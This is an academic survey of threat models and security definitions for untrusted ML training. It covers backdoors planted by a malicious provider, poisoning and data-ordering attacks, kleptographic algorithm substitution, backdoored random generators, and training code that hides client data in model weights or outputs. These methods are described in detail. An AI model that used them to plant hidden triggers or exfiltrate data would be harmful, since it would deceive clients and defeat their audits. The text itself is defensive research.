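# Defining security against malicious machine learning training algorithms

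## Untrusted training: who can tamper, where, and the terms needed to say so

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Training at a useful scale takes data, hardware, energy and expertise that many organisations lack, so they pass the work to specialists. Cloud companies sell training as a service, and a few laboratories train the large general-purpose models that much other software depends on. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that users can check some simple properties of a model they receive, but will find it hard to confirm guarantees about its worst-case behaviour.

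A dishonest specialist who writes or runs the training algorithm could make the model change its answers on a secret signal, or hide the customer's private data in the weights and collect it later. Researchers who study malicious training algorithms want to define security against such a person precisely enough to prove that a training procedure meets the definition, or that none can.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train it. Snoogle delivers a classifier that does well on the bank's tests but contains a hidden mechanism that lets a tiny change to an application, such as requesting 20,003 instead of 20,000, turn a refusal into an approval.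 Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want loans. Below, Snoogle is the provider and the bank is the client. The auditor is anyone who tries to tell a subverted model from an honest one, whether the bank's own staff or a regulator. The hidden mechanism is a backdoor, and the secret that lets Snoogle work out the right change is the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable, in senses that depend on the definitions below.

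### Training as a randomised algorithm

Write $S$ for the client's $n$ records, drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of loan applications, and $r$ for the random numbers that training consumes. Honest training is then an algorithm

$$M = \mathrm{Train}(S; r)$$

that returns a model $M$. The random numbers do a lot of work. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, list where they enter: they split the data into training and test sets, set the initial weights, pick the small batches of records from which the algorithm computes each adjustment, and, in a technique known as dropout, decide which parts of the network to switch off for a moment. With the same records and different random numbers, the bank would get a different model.

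Honest training defines a probability distribution over models, and the bank sees only one draw, so there is no single correct model to compare with the one Snoogle sends. The bank could in principle demand $r$ and repeat the whole computation, but a client able to do that would have little need for a provider. Even then, the two results may not match exactly. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) notes that results on graphics processors also depend on randomness in the hardware and operating system.

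The bank can easily keep back some records and measure the model's accuracy on them. This is a good test of average behaviour, but it can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves on one ordinary application in a million, and the bank tests it on 10,000. The chance that no test record falls in the bad region is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99 per cent. If one does, the bank sees a single wrong decision among the usual mistakes. Snoogle's customers, however, deliberately craft their applications to fall in the bad region.

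The standard theory of learning has the same limit. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a training algorithm succeeds if

$$\Pr\big[\,\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(M) \le \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c) + \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(M)$ is the model's expected loss on a record drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is a class of rules to compete with. If the loss counts wrong decisions, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ mean that, with probability at least 95 per cent, the bank's classifier errs at most one percentage point more often than the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$. The number of records this takes grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, with $\log(1/\delta)$ and with the VC dimension of the class of models from which the algorithm chooses. VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class is: it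 is the size of the largest set of points to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. Take the rules "approve if income is at least $t$". For a single applicant, some $t$ approves and some other $t$ refuses. For two applicants with different incomes, no $t$ approves the poorer and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1.

The PAC guarantee bounds only the average error over $\mathcal{D}$. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that this matters for security, because a model can reach 100 per cent accuracy and still be wrong throughout a region to which $\mathcal{D}$ gives zero probability. A backdoored loan classifier can therefore satisfy the PAC guarantee. More records would shrink $\varepsilon$, but the bank still wouldn't know how the classifier handles the applications that Snoogle's customers will send.

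### Where tampering is possible

The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) list four things an adversary may modify: the training data, the random numbers, the training algorithm and the finished model.

Data is the most familiar of these. In *SCR* (2026), a malicious contributor alters some training images, and their labels if necessary, so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. The contributor has no influence over the training procedure.

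An attacker can tamper with the random numbers without changing the data. For example, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor merely by changing the order in which the algorithm reads natural, unaltered records. The source of randomness is also not well guarded in practice. Prabhu and colleagues found machine learning software that derives its seed from a fixed string or from the system clock. The seed is the starting value from which a generator computes all its later output, so anyone who learns it can recompute the whole sequence.

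Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked the training code. Their attacker changes only the part that computes the loss, the number that tells the algorithm how wrong the model currently is, and never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model. For each batch, the malicious code computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$. It then makes altered copies of the inputs that contain a trigger (the feature that will later activate the backdoor), gives them the labels the attacker wants, and computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*}$ on those. What it hands back is a weighted sum,

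$$\ell = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*} .$$

An attacker who cannot watch the run cannot tune the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ in advance, so the code finds them during training with an optimisation method that balances conflicting objectives. The rest of the program is unchanged. With this technique, the two researchers made a model that counts faces in a photograph also recognise particular people. The tests in three popular code collections at the time would have missed the change because they checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

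Finally, a provider can train honestly and edit the weights afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered the last layer of a trained face-recognition network so that it no longer matched one selected person to their own photographs, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

The tamperer may be the provider hired to train the model, one of its employees, or whoever wrote a software library that the provider uses in good faith. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models. Posts on Chinese social media mentioned injected code and altered parameters. The incident seems to have been sabotage rather than a backdoor, but inserting a backdoor would require the same kind of access.

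### Stating the threat

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues say that a threat model must specify both the adversary's capabilities and its goal, and that one can reason mathematically about security only once both are fixed. A list of weak points is therefore not enough, and neither is saying that Snoogle is malicious. A threat model could say that Snoogle must run the bank's code on the bank's records but supplies the random numbers, and that it wants to be able to flip any decision. If Snoogle instead wanted to refuse everyone from one postcode, or to smuggle out the customer records, we would need a different definition of security and perhaps a different defence, even though its capabilities were the same.

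The rule also separates malicious training from two better-known problems. Let $f(x)$ be the correct decision on application $x$. In data poisoning the algorithm is honest and the data is corrupt:

$$M' = \mathrm{Train}(S'; r), \qquad S' \text{ differs from } S \text{ in at most } \beta n \text{ records.}$$

With 100,000 loan records and $\beta = 0.01$, the attacker may alter 1,000 records. The attacker usually wants to make $M'$ much less accurate than $M$, or to plant a backdoor while keeping accuracy high. Because $\beta$ limits the attacker, theorists can bound how much corruption a learning algorithm can withstand. Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and a co-author that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ unless $\beta \le \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy therefore requires that the attacker alter no more than about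 9 per cent of the records.

With adversarial examples, data and algorithm are both honest, and the attacker arrives after training with a crafted input:

$$M = \mathrm{Train}(S; r), \qquad \text{find } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \gamma \text{ and } M(x') \ne f(x).$$

Here $\gamma$ bounds how far the attacker may move the input. The applicant in this case exploits a mistake that nobody planted, and any other applicant who searches hard enough can exploit it too.

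A malicious provider replaces the algorithm itself:

$$(\tilde{M}, k) = \widetilde{\mathrm{Train}}(S; r).$$

The client receives $\tilde{M}$, and the provider keeps $k$, which is the backdoor key if the goal is a backdoor. No fraction $\beta$ limits the damage, since the provider can set every weight. But the provider wants to avoid being caught, so $\tilde{M}$ has to pass for an output of $\mathrm{Train}$.

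In practice the techniques overlap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code creates poisoned examples during training, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers a provider who receives clean data from a client, poisons it, and then trains in the standard way. Both count as malicious training because the client's data was clean and the party controlling training was dishonest. A backdoor holder also crafts inputs after training, like someone who finds adversarial examples, but does so with a key that others lack.

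### Terms from cryptography

Whether a model can "pass for an output of $\mathrm{Train}$" depends on who examines it and what resources they have. The definitions of subverted training use terms from cryptography to specify both.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size $n$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to finish. Polynomial time is the usual proxy for "feasible", and cryptographers normally also let the algorithm use random numbers.

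A function of $n$ is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it eventually drops below $1/p(n)$ and stays there. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not, even though $2^{-n}$ is the larger of the two at $n = 10$, where it is about 0.001 and $1/n^{10}$ is a ten-billionth. The order reverses only for larger $n$. An adversary with a negligible chance of success on each attempt can try a polynomial number of times and still have only a negligible chance of succeeding.

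Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, regardless of computing power. For densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ it is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_0,\rho_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |\rho_0(x)-\rho_1(x)|\,dx ,$$

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. A fair coin and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time are at distance 0.01. Someone who sees one toss of a coin picked at random from the two can guess which it was with probability at most 0.505, however clever the method.

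Computational indistinguishability is the weaker requirement that no feasible test can tell two distributions apart. Formally, $P_n$ and $Q_n$ are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ that may use random numbers,

$$\big|\Pr_{z \sim P_n}[A(z)=1] - \Pr_{z \sim Q_n}[A(z)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}$ is a negligible function. The standard example is a cryptographically secure random number generator. Let it stretch a secret seed of 256 bits into a million bits. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ different outputs, a vanishing share of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so its total variation distance from true randomness is almost 1. An auditor with unlimited time could try all the seeds. A feasible auditor, if the generator is secure, sees noise.

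A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. One generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, another uses the secret key to sign a message, and the third uses the public key to accept or reject a message with its signature. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time adversary who knows the public key, and has obtained signatures on messages of its choice, can forge a signature on a new message only with negligible probability. If the bank signs its loan offers, anyone can check an offer for 20,000, but a customer who changes the figure to 200,000 cannot produce a matching signature. Signatures are useful to a malicious provider because they make it possible to create inputs that a program can recognise but only the key holder can produce.

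Signatures and secure generators rely on problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve (P = NP), neither could exist. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on what a solution by AI could mean for encryption. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes news reports that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems, though government agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. A bound on total variation distance does not depend on any assumption that a problem is hard.

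Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the party looking for the backdoor. A black-box auditor can submit loan applications and read the decisions, which is the bank's position if the model stays on Snoogle's servers. A white-box auditor has the full description of the model, including its weights, and in their version the training data too. Anyone with the weights can also run the model, so if no feasible white-box auditor can detect a backdoor, no feasible black-box auditor can either, though the reverse does not hold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead applies the terms to attacks. In its usage, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and a black-box attacker knows little beyond the answers to queries. That distinction doesn't help here, because a malicious provider built the model and knows all of it.

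## How cryptography defines a subverted algorithm, and where learning differs

Cryptographers had to define malicious algorithms long before people outsourced the training of neural networks. In papers from 1996 and 1997, Adam Young and Moti Yung described what they called kleptography, in which an attacker plants altered encryption software on a victim's computer and the software leaks secrets through its ordinary output. As Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz explain in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, the attack is asymmetric because the planted program contains only the attacker's public key, and reading the leak requires the matching private key. The leak can't be noticed by watching the program's output. Someone who takes the program apart may find the attack, but still can't read what other copies are leaking.

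Some cryptographers thought this far-fetched until Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) then formally defined the threat in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*. They call it an algorithm substitution attack, in which someone replaces a program's encryption routine with one that looks the same from outside.

### Two games with opposite keys

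The honest routine $E$ takes a user's key $K$ and a message $M$ and returns a ciphertext $C$. A decryption routine $D$ uses the same key to turn $C$ back into $M$. The attacker replaces $E$ with a subverted routine $\tilde{E}$, which takes the same inputs and has a subversion key $\tilde{K}$ built in.

If $\tilde{E}$ could output anything, it could encrypt $K$ under $\tilde{K}$ and send the result in place of the message. Users would notice, because their messages would no longer decrypt. Bellare and colleagues therefore consider only subversions that meet a decryptability condition, which requires that the honest $D$, given only $K$, recover every message that $\tilde{E}$ encrypts.

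They then define two games. In each, a referee tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, answers all encryption requests with $E$ or all of them with $\tilde{E}$. The player chooses messages, sees the ciphertexts and guesses which routine is running. In the detection game the player stands for the users, who know their own keys but not $\tilde{K}$. In the surveillance game the player is the attacker, who knows $\tilde{K}$ but not the users' keys. The score in both is

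$$\mathrm{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] - 1 ,$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a player who is always right.

An encryption scheme is secure against surveillance if the attacker's advantage is small for every subversion that meets the decryptability condition. This definition is strict, since a scheme counts as broken when the attacker can tell that the subverted code is running, even if they can't read any messages. The strictness is useful because we don't have to list everything an attacker might want to learn. If ciphertexts from $\tilde{E}$ look the same as honest ones even to the holder of $\tilde{K}$, the attacker has gained nothing from the substitution.

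The detection game has a narrower use, which is to show that nobody will catch the attacker by looking at ciphertexts. This follows if every feasible test scores low. If some test scores high, users may still be unsafe because, as Bellare and colleagues point out, they probably wouldn't know what to look for.

### Leaking a key by redrawing random numbers

Most encryption routines use fresh random numbers for each message, so that encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. The attack exploits this randomness. Let $F$ be a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. To anyone without $F$'s key, its values look like independent coin tosses. To leak bit $j$ of the user's key, $\tilde{E}$ does the following.

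1. Draw random numbers $\delta$ and compute $C = E(K, M; \delta)$.
2. Compute the bit $F(\tilde{K}, C \,\|\, j)$, where $\|$ joins two strings.
3. If it equals the $j$-th bit of $K$, send $C$. Otherwise start again.

Each draw succeeds with probability $\tfrac12$, so the expected number of draws is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \cdot 2^{-n} = 2 .$$

Leaking a 128-bit key one bit per message takes 128 messages and about 256 encryptions, instead of the usual 128. The attacker intercepts the ciphertexts and applies $F$ to each to recover the key. To leak $t$ bits per message, the routine must match $t$ bits, which takes $2^t$ encryptions per message on average. At eight bits per message, the attacker needs 16 messages, but the routine performs about 4,096 encryptions.

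Every one of these ciphertexts decrypts properly, because $E$ itself produced it from random numbers that it might have drawn anyway. The harder question is whether a user who knows $K$ could notice a bias. Suppose $\delta$ has $d$ possible values and each gives a different ciphertext. The subverted routine rules out about half of them, but without $\tilde{K}$ nobody knows which half. If we treat $F$ as a random table of coin tosses, every value of $\delta$ is equally likely to survive, and the attack fails only when no value matches, which has probability $2^{-d}$. Each value therefore comes up with probability $(1-2^{-d})/d$ instead of $1/d$. For a test that sees $q$ ciphertexts, Bellare and colleagues prove that

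$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{det}} \le \frac{q}{2^{d}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}_F ,$$

where the last term measures how well a feasible adversary can tell $F$ from a random function. Seven random bits are enough to make $d = 128$, and the first term is then about $3 \times 10^{-33}$ for a million ciphertexts.

The defence is to leave $\tilde{E}$ no choice of ciphertext. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for any key, message and position in the conversation, $D$ accepts at most one ciphertext as an encryption of that message. The decryptability condition then forces $\tilde{E}$ to output exactly what $E$ would have output, so the attacker's surveillance advantage is 0. Such a scheme can replace random numbers with a counter that sender and receiver both keep. Making honest encryption deterministic isn't enough, because if $D$ ignored the last bit of each ciphertext, for example, $\tilde{E}$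 could put a bit of the key there. The ordinary privacy of the scheme doesn't help either, because it protects against people who don't have $K$, and $\tilde{E}$ is given $K$.

The theorem covers only what ciphertexts reveal. Subverted code could also leak a key through the timing of its messages. Armour and Poettering's *Subverting Decryption in AEAD* attacks the decryption routine, which the theorem assumes to be honest. Colombo and Vizár's *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (2025) studies an attacker who substitutes the algorithm and also steals keys by other means.

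### Subversions that wait for a rare input

The decryptability condition has a more serious weakness. A routine could compare each message with a 128-bit subversion key $\tilde{K}$, encrypt normally if they differ, and append the user's key to the ciphertext if they match. A tester who doesn't know $\tilde{K}$ would have to guess it, and a trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. The attacker only needs to get one chosen message encrypted. The trigger could also be a username or a network address.

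This attack works on any ordinary encryption scheme, including one with unique ciphertexts. The 2014 definition excludes it because one message in $2^{128}$ fails to decrypt and the condition allows no exceptions. But users will never find this flaw, so an attacker has no reason to care about it. If we relax the condition to allow a negligible rate of failure, no practical scheme meets the definition any more.

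The repair is to drop the decryptability condition and put the detector after the attack. The attacker plays the surveillance game first. A detector then receives the user's key and a record of every message and ciphertext, and guesses which routine was running. A scheme resists subversion if a single efficient detector satisfies

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{srv}} \le \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{det}}$$

against every subversion and every attacker. Schemes with unique ciphertexts pass. Their detector encrypts each recorded message again with the honest routine and compares. The attacker learns something only if a ciphertext differs from the honest one, and then the detector sees the difference too. The price is that somebody must keep the records and check them, and the alarm may come after the key has leaked.

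### Watchdogs, reverse firewalls and backdoored generators

Bellare and colleagues assume that key generation is honest, but in the watchdog model the adversary may supply every program in the scheme. The watchdog is a tester that has the specification, runs the supplied programs as black boxes, and accepts or rejects them. A scheme is subversion-resistant if there is a single efficient watchdog such that, for every efficient adversary, either the watchdog has a non-negligible chance of telling the adversary's programs from the specification, or the adversary has only a negligible advantage in the usual security game played with those programs.

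An offline watchdog tests the programs once, before use. An online watchdog also monitors the messages that users exchange later, so it can detect a rare trigger when the attacker uses it. An omniscient watchdog also has access to the users' secrets. The offline watchdog takes the least effort to run, and its chance of detecting subversion is easy to calculate. If a deterministic program departs from its specification on a fraction $p$ of some distribution that the watchdog can sample, $N$ independent tests detect this with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$ and 3,000 tests, that is about 95 per cent.

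Programs that use random numbers are harder to test because two honest runs give different results. One solution is to split such a program into a part that only produces random bits and a part that turns them into a key by a fixed rule. The watchdog can compare the second part with its specification, and the user can put the random bits through a hash function (a public scrambling function) to break any pattern the adversary planted. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues develop encryption for this kind of setting, whereas earlier results needed trusted components or other limits on the adversary.

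Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz assume that the user's computer may be compromised and put a second machine, called a reverse firewall, between it and the network to modify its incoming and outgoing messages. The firewall must not break the protocol when the computer works correctly. If the computer is compromised, the firewall must preserve the protocol's security and stop the computer from leaking information. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets, and a user can chain several so that one working firewall is enough.

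In ElGamal encryption, for example, a ciphertext has the form $(g^r, m h^r)$, where $m$ is the message, $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is random. The firewall picks its own random $s$ and multiplies the two parts by $g^s$ and $h^s$:

$$(g^r,\; m h^r) \;\longmapsto\; (g^{r+s},\; m h^{r+s}) .$$

The message is the same, but $r+s$ is uniformly random however the computer chose $r$, so the computer can no longer leak anything by redrawing $r$. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applies firewalls of this kind to secure messaging.

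A firewall cannot remove information that the protocol is meant to deliver. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give the example of a commitment scheme, in which a sender locks in a value and reveals it later. Since the sender's computer supplies the value, a compromised computer can always use it to send information to the receiver. A trained model has the same problem on a much larger scale.

Random number generators can also contain backdoors. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues) considers a saboteur who sets the generator's public parameters and keeps a matching secret. The output must look random to anyone without the secret. The saboteur uses the secret to try to win one of three games: distinguish the output from true randomness, work out the generator's current internal state, or compute any one output from any other.

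They give a simple construction. The saboteur publishes $X = g^x$ and keeps $x$. From a state $s$, the generator outputs $g^s$ and moves to the state $X^s$. The saboteur takes the output and raises it to the power $x$:

$$(g^s)^x = (g^x)^s = X^s .$$

That is the next state, and it determines all of the generator's later output. The Dual EC generator, which NIST standardised and later withdrew, has the same structure except that it drops 16 bits of each output, so the holder of its secret would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities. Dodis and colleagues prove that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that the backdoors can be stronger than Dodis and colleagues had envisaged.

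A user can try to guard against a sabotaged generator by processing its output before using it, for instance by hashing it. Dodis and colleagues show that whether this works depends on when the saboteur learns the method. If the saboteur knows the exact function while designing the generator, the generator can redraw its output until the hashed value leaks the next bit of its encrypted state, using the same loop as the attack on encryption. If the user adds a random value to the hash after the saboteur has fixed the design, the precaution works, even if the saboteur learns that value later.

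### What changes when the algorithm learns

The two games apply to training if $E$ is the honest training algorithm, $\tilde{E}$ is Snoogle's subverted one, and the players examine a model instead of ciphertexts. The auditor plays the detection game without the key $k$, and Snoogle plays the other game with it. Training lacks several things that the cryptographic results rely on.

Anyone with the key can check a ciphertext exactly, by decrypting it. For loan decisions the bank has only its accuracy test, and that can miss even fairly common misbehaviour. If the honest model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the error rate measured on 10,000 records has a standard deviation of

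$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022 ,$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. A subversion that adds a wrong decision on one application in a thousand would be lost in the noise. We could replace "always decrypts" with "is about as accurate as an honest model", but a huge number of models would qualify, and the unique-ciphertext theorem works because only one output does. This is one reason why Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to a specified training algorithm: a subverted model has to resemble what that algorithm produces, whatever its mistakes.

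The bank also lacks a known input distribution. An offline watchdog can test a program only on inputs it can sample, and it can't sample the applications that Snoogle's customers will craft. Testing the training code in advance has the same problem, except that the input is now a whole dataset. Snoogle's code could train correctly on every public dataset and plant a backdoor only when it detects the column names in the bank's files, like the encryption routine that misbehaves on only one message. Checking the actual run afterwards would catch this, but it means repeating the run, which takes little compute for encryption and a lot for training.

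Repeated sampling also takes the attacker far more computation in learning than in encryption. A routine that redraws a ciphertext twice will not attract attention, but if Snoogle had to repeat whole training runs until a keyed function of the model gave the right 10 bits, it would need about 1,000 runs. This protects the bank very little, because a provider who can edit the weights doesn't need to retrain. The auditor loses more than the attacker does, because users of encryption software can collect millions of ciphertexts, while the bank receives one model. Suppose the subversion leaves a mark in 1 per cent of the models it produces, and honest training never does. The bank would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing the mark. If 500 clients of Snoogle all looked for it, the chance that at least one would find it is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99 per cent. A definition should therefore specify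 how many models the auditor sees.

A model can also hide far more information than a ciphertext. The attack on encryption leaks one bit at a time, whereas a model with a million weights could carry a million bits in the least significant digits alone. Something like a reverse firewall could remove some of this information. For example, the client can randomly reorder the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has $1000!$ possible orders, enough to encode about 8,500 bits, and the shuffle erases all of those bits. It does not remove information hidden in the network's behaviour, because it preserves the behaviour the client paid for.

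Moreover, the client keeps running the model on inputs that strangers choose, so the provider can act long after delivery, whereas a ciphertext has no further use once the recipient decrypts it. A definition of backdoors therefore needs a step in which the attacker uses the key to prepare an input for the delivered object, and the games for encryption have no such step. On the other hand, a client with the weights can inspect the model's internals, while the users in the detection game see only the encryption routine's outputs. Young and Yung's asymmetry helps a malicious provider here, because an expert who finds the mechanism in a model that contains only a public key still can't operate it.

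Finally, providers can have different goals. The surveillance game doesn't need a list of goals because it tests only whether the attacker can tell the two routines apart. That test still makes sense for the author of a training library who never sees the bank's data or the training run. If the author holds $k$, studies the published model and still can't tell which code trained it, the subverted code has not passed on any of the data. But when Snoogle runs the training itself, it has already seen the data and knows which code it ran. The test is then pointless, and we have to ask what $k$ allows Snoogle to do, such as turning a refusal into an approval. If the goal is to refuse everyone from one postcode, there may be no key at all, and the harm happens without any further action by Snoogle.

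The two-game structure still works with these changes. It separates who can notice a subversion from who can exploit it, and it requires a definition to specify what each player knows. The second game only needs a separate winning condition for each goal.

The other idea that carries over to learning is to remove the provider's freedom of choice. If the bank fixes the algorithm, the records $S$ and the random numbers $r$, and the hardware gives repeatable results, then $\mathrm{Train}(S; r)$ is a single model. This model corresponds to the unique ciphertext, and any other model is evidence of tampering. All three have to be fixed, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that control of the random numbers alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. They suggest three ways to remove that control: the client supplies the random numbers, the provider proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers,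 at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The work on backdoored generators suggests also choosing $r$ only after Snoogle has committed to its code, so that Snoogle can't design the code around the numbers.

The bank still has to check that it received the right model, either by repeating the training or by demanding a proof from the provider. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. All of this assumes that the two sides have agreed on $\mathrm{Train}$. An encryption scheme has a published specification against which anyone can compare the software. But a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise as well as its computers is asking Snoogle to choose the training algorithm, so the bank has no honest version to compare with. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it to future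 work.

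## Training code that hides its data inside the model

A bank that doesn't trust Snoogle with its data can download Snoogle's training code, run it on its own computers with no network connection, and then delete everything except the model. Snoogle sees neither the data nor the training run, but *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows that it could still get hold of the data if it can later see or query the model.

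The setting resembles the online marketplaces of the time, where developers sold training programs that ran on the marketplace's servers. One of these, Algorithmia, advised customers who worried about leaks to use only programs that had no internet access. Song and colleagues assume that this isolation works perfectly and that nothing survives training except the model. The client then measures the model's accuracy on records kept out of training and compares it with accuracy on the training records, because a large gap would suggest that the model had memorised its examples instead of learning general rules. The provider succeeds if the model passes these tests and the provider can later reconstruct training records from the weights or from answers to queries. With queries, the provider sees only the predicted class, with no confidence score.

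This resembles the attack on encryption software, where the planted code handles the user's key but can leak it to the code's author only through the program's ordinary output.

Honestly trained models also leak information, because they often respond a little differently to records they were trained on than to new ones. An outsider can sometimes use this difference to guess whether a particular person was in the training data. Song and colleagues liken this to a side channel, through which information escapes a system by accident. Their own attack is a covert channel, in which a sender inside the system deliberately encodes a message for a receiver outside, using a code agreed in advance. A covert channel can carry much more information than a side channel. It also needs a different definition of security, because the bank can't work out what Snoogle's code could be designed to send by measuring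 how much honest training leaks.

### Hiding data in the weights and in the answers

Computers store each weight with more precision than the model needs. The provider's code can therefore train the model normally and then overwrite the low-order digits of its weights with training data. It can also add a term to the training loss that pulls the weights towards values or signs that encode the data. A client who reads the code would see a term that looks much like regularisation, a routine penalty that keeps models simple.

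Song and colleagues tried the overwriting method on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They replaced the 22 low-order bits in each of its 2.6 million 32-bit weights. This made room for 57 million bits, or about 7 megabytes, which was enough for 70 per cent of the 10,000-document training corpus in compressed form. They recovered all of the stored data without error, and the classifier's accuracy changed by about a tenth of a percentage point. They had encrypted the data first, so the overwritten bits would look like noise to anyone without the key. The client can still erase the hidden data by replacing the low-order bits with random ones, with no loss of accuracy if the classifier doesn't depend on those bits.

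That doesn't help if the data is in the model's behaviour. The code can add synthetic inputs to the training set, such as images that the provider can regenerate from a secret key, and give them labels that encode the real data. The model learns its intended task and memorises the synthetic labels. Later the provider regenerates the same inputs, queries the model with them and decodes the data from the labels it returns. With $c$ classes, each answer carries at most $\log_2 c$ bits. The code leaves the training algorithm itself unchanged, and adding artificial examples is common practice.

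Song and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female, so each answer carries one bit. A face of 50 by 50 grey pixels, at four bits per pixel, takes 10,000 bits. The code added 170,000 synthetic images to about 57,000 real ones, and the researchers recovered 17 recognisable faces. Accuracy fell from 97.4 to 96.9 per cent. A client might have noticed that each pass through the data took about four times as long as it should. The same attack on a network that recognises 530 different people lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.7 points, which is harder to hide from a client who knows what accuracy to expect.

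Larger models can hide more data. Song and colleagues trained versions of an image network that differed only in the width of one layer, each with 11,000 synthetic inputs. All of them did about equally well on the real task, but the narrower ones memorized far fewer of the synthetic labels. The attack uses capacity that the task doesn't need, and the largest model in these experiments was tiny by present standards.

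Data hidden in the low-order digits is easily damaged when clients compress a model or train it further, as they often do before using it. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, present an attack called GradLock that is designed to survive these changes. The code writes training images into some of the weights at the start and prevents training from changing those weights, so the rest of the network learns to work around them. The researchers recovered the images almost perfectly, and could still recognise them after reducing the weights to 8-bit precision, removing 30 per cent of the weights, or training the pruned network for another 20 rounds. At the default setting, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

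Kim and colleagues also gave the code to 30 final-year software students and asked them to train a face recognition model with it. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part, using an AI code reviewer. The students knew little about deep learning, so this is weak evidence about professional teams. I am also wary of the claim that statistical tests on the weights can't easily expose the attack.

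On one of their three datasets, the weights of the attacked models had a standard deviation of 0.106, about half the 0.214 of honest models, and an auditor who trained a few honest models for comparison could well notice the difference. Kim and colleagues concede that reordering the network's units, the shuffle described above, could stop the attacker from finding the images. Similar attacks now target language models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious model code that looks for secrets in a user's data while the user trains a model on it locally.

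### Least privilege for learning

Song and colleagues concluded that clients should demand to see the code and understand it. They also proposed applying the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives a program only the access it needs for its job. Under this principle, a model would capture only as much about its training data as its task requires. They left open how to formalise the principle, find practical training methods that satisfy it, and certify those methods.

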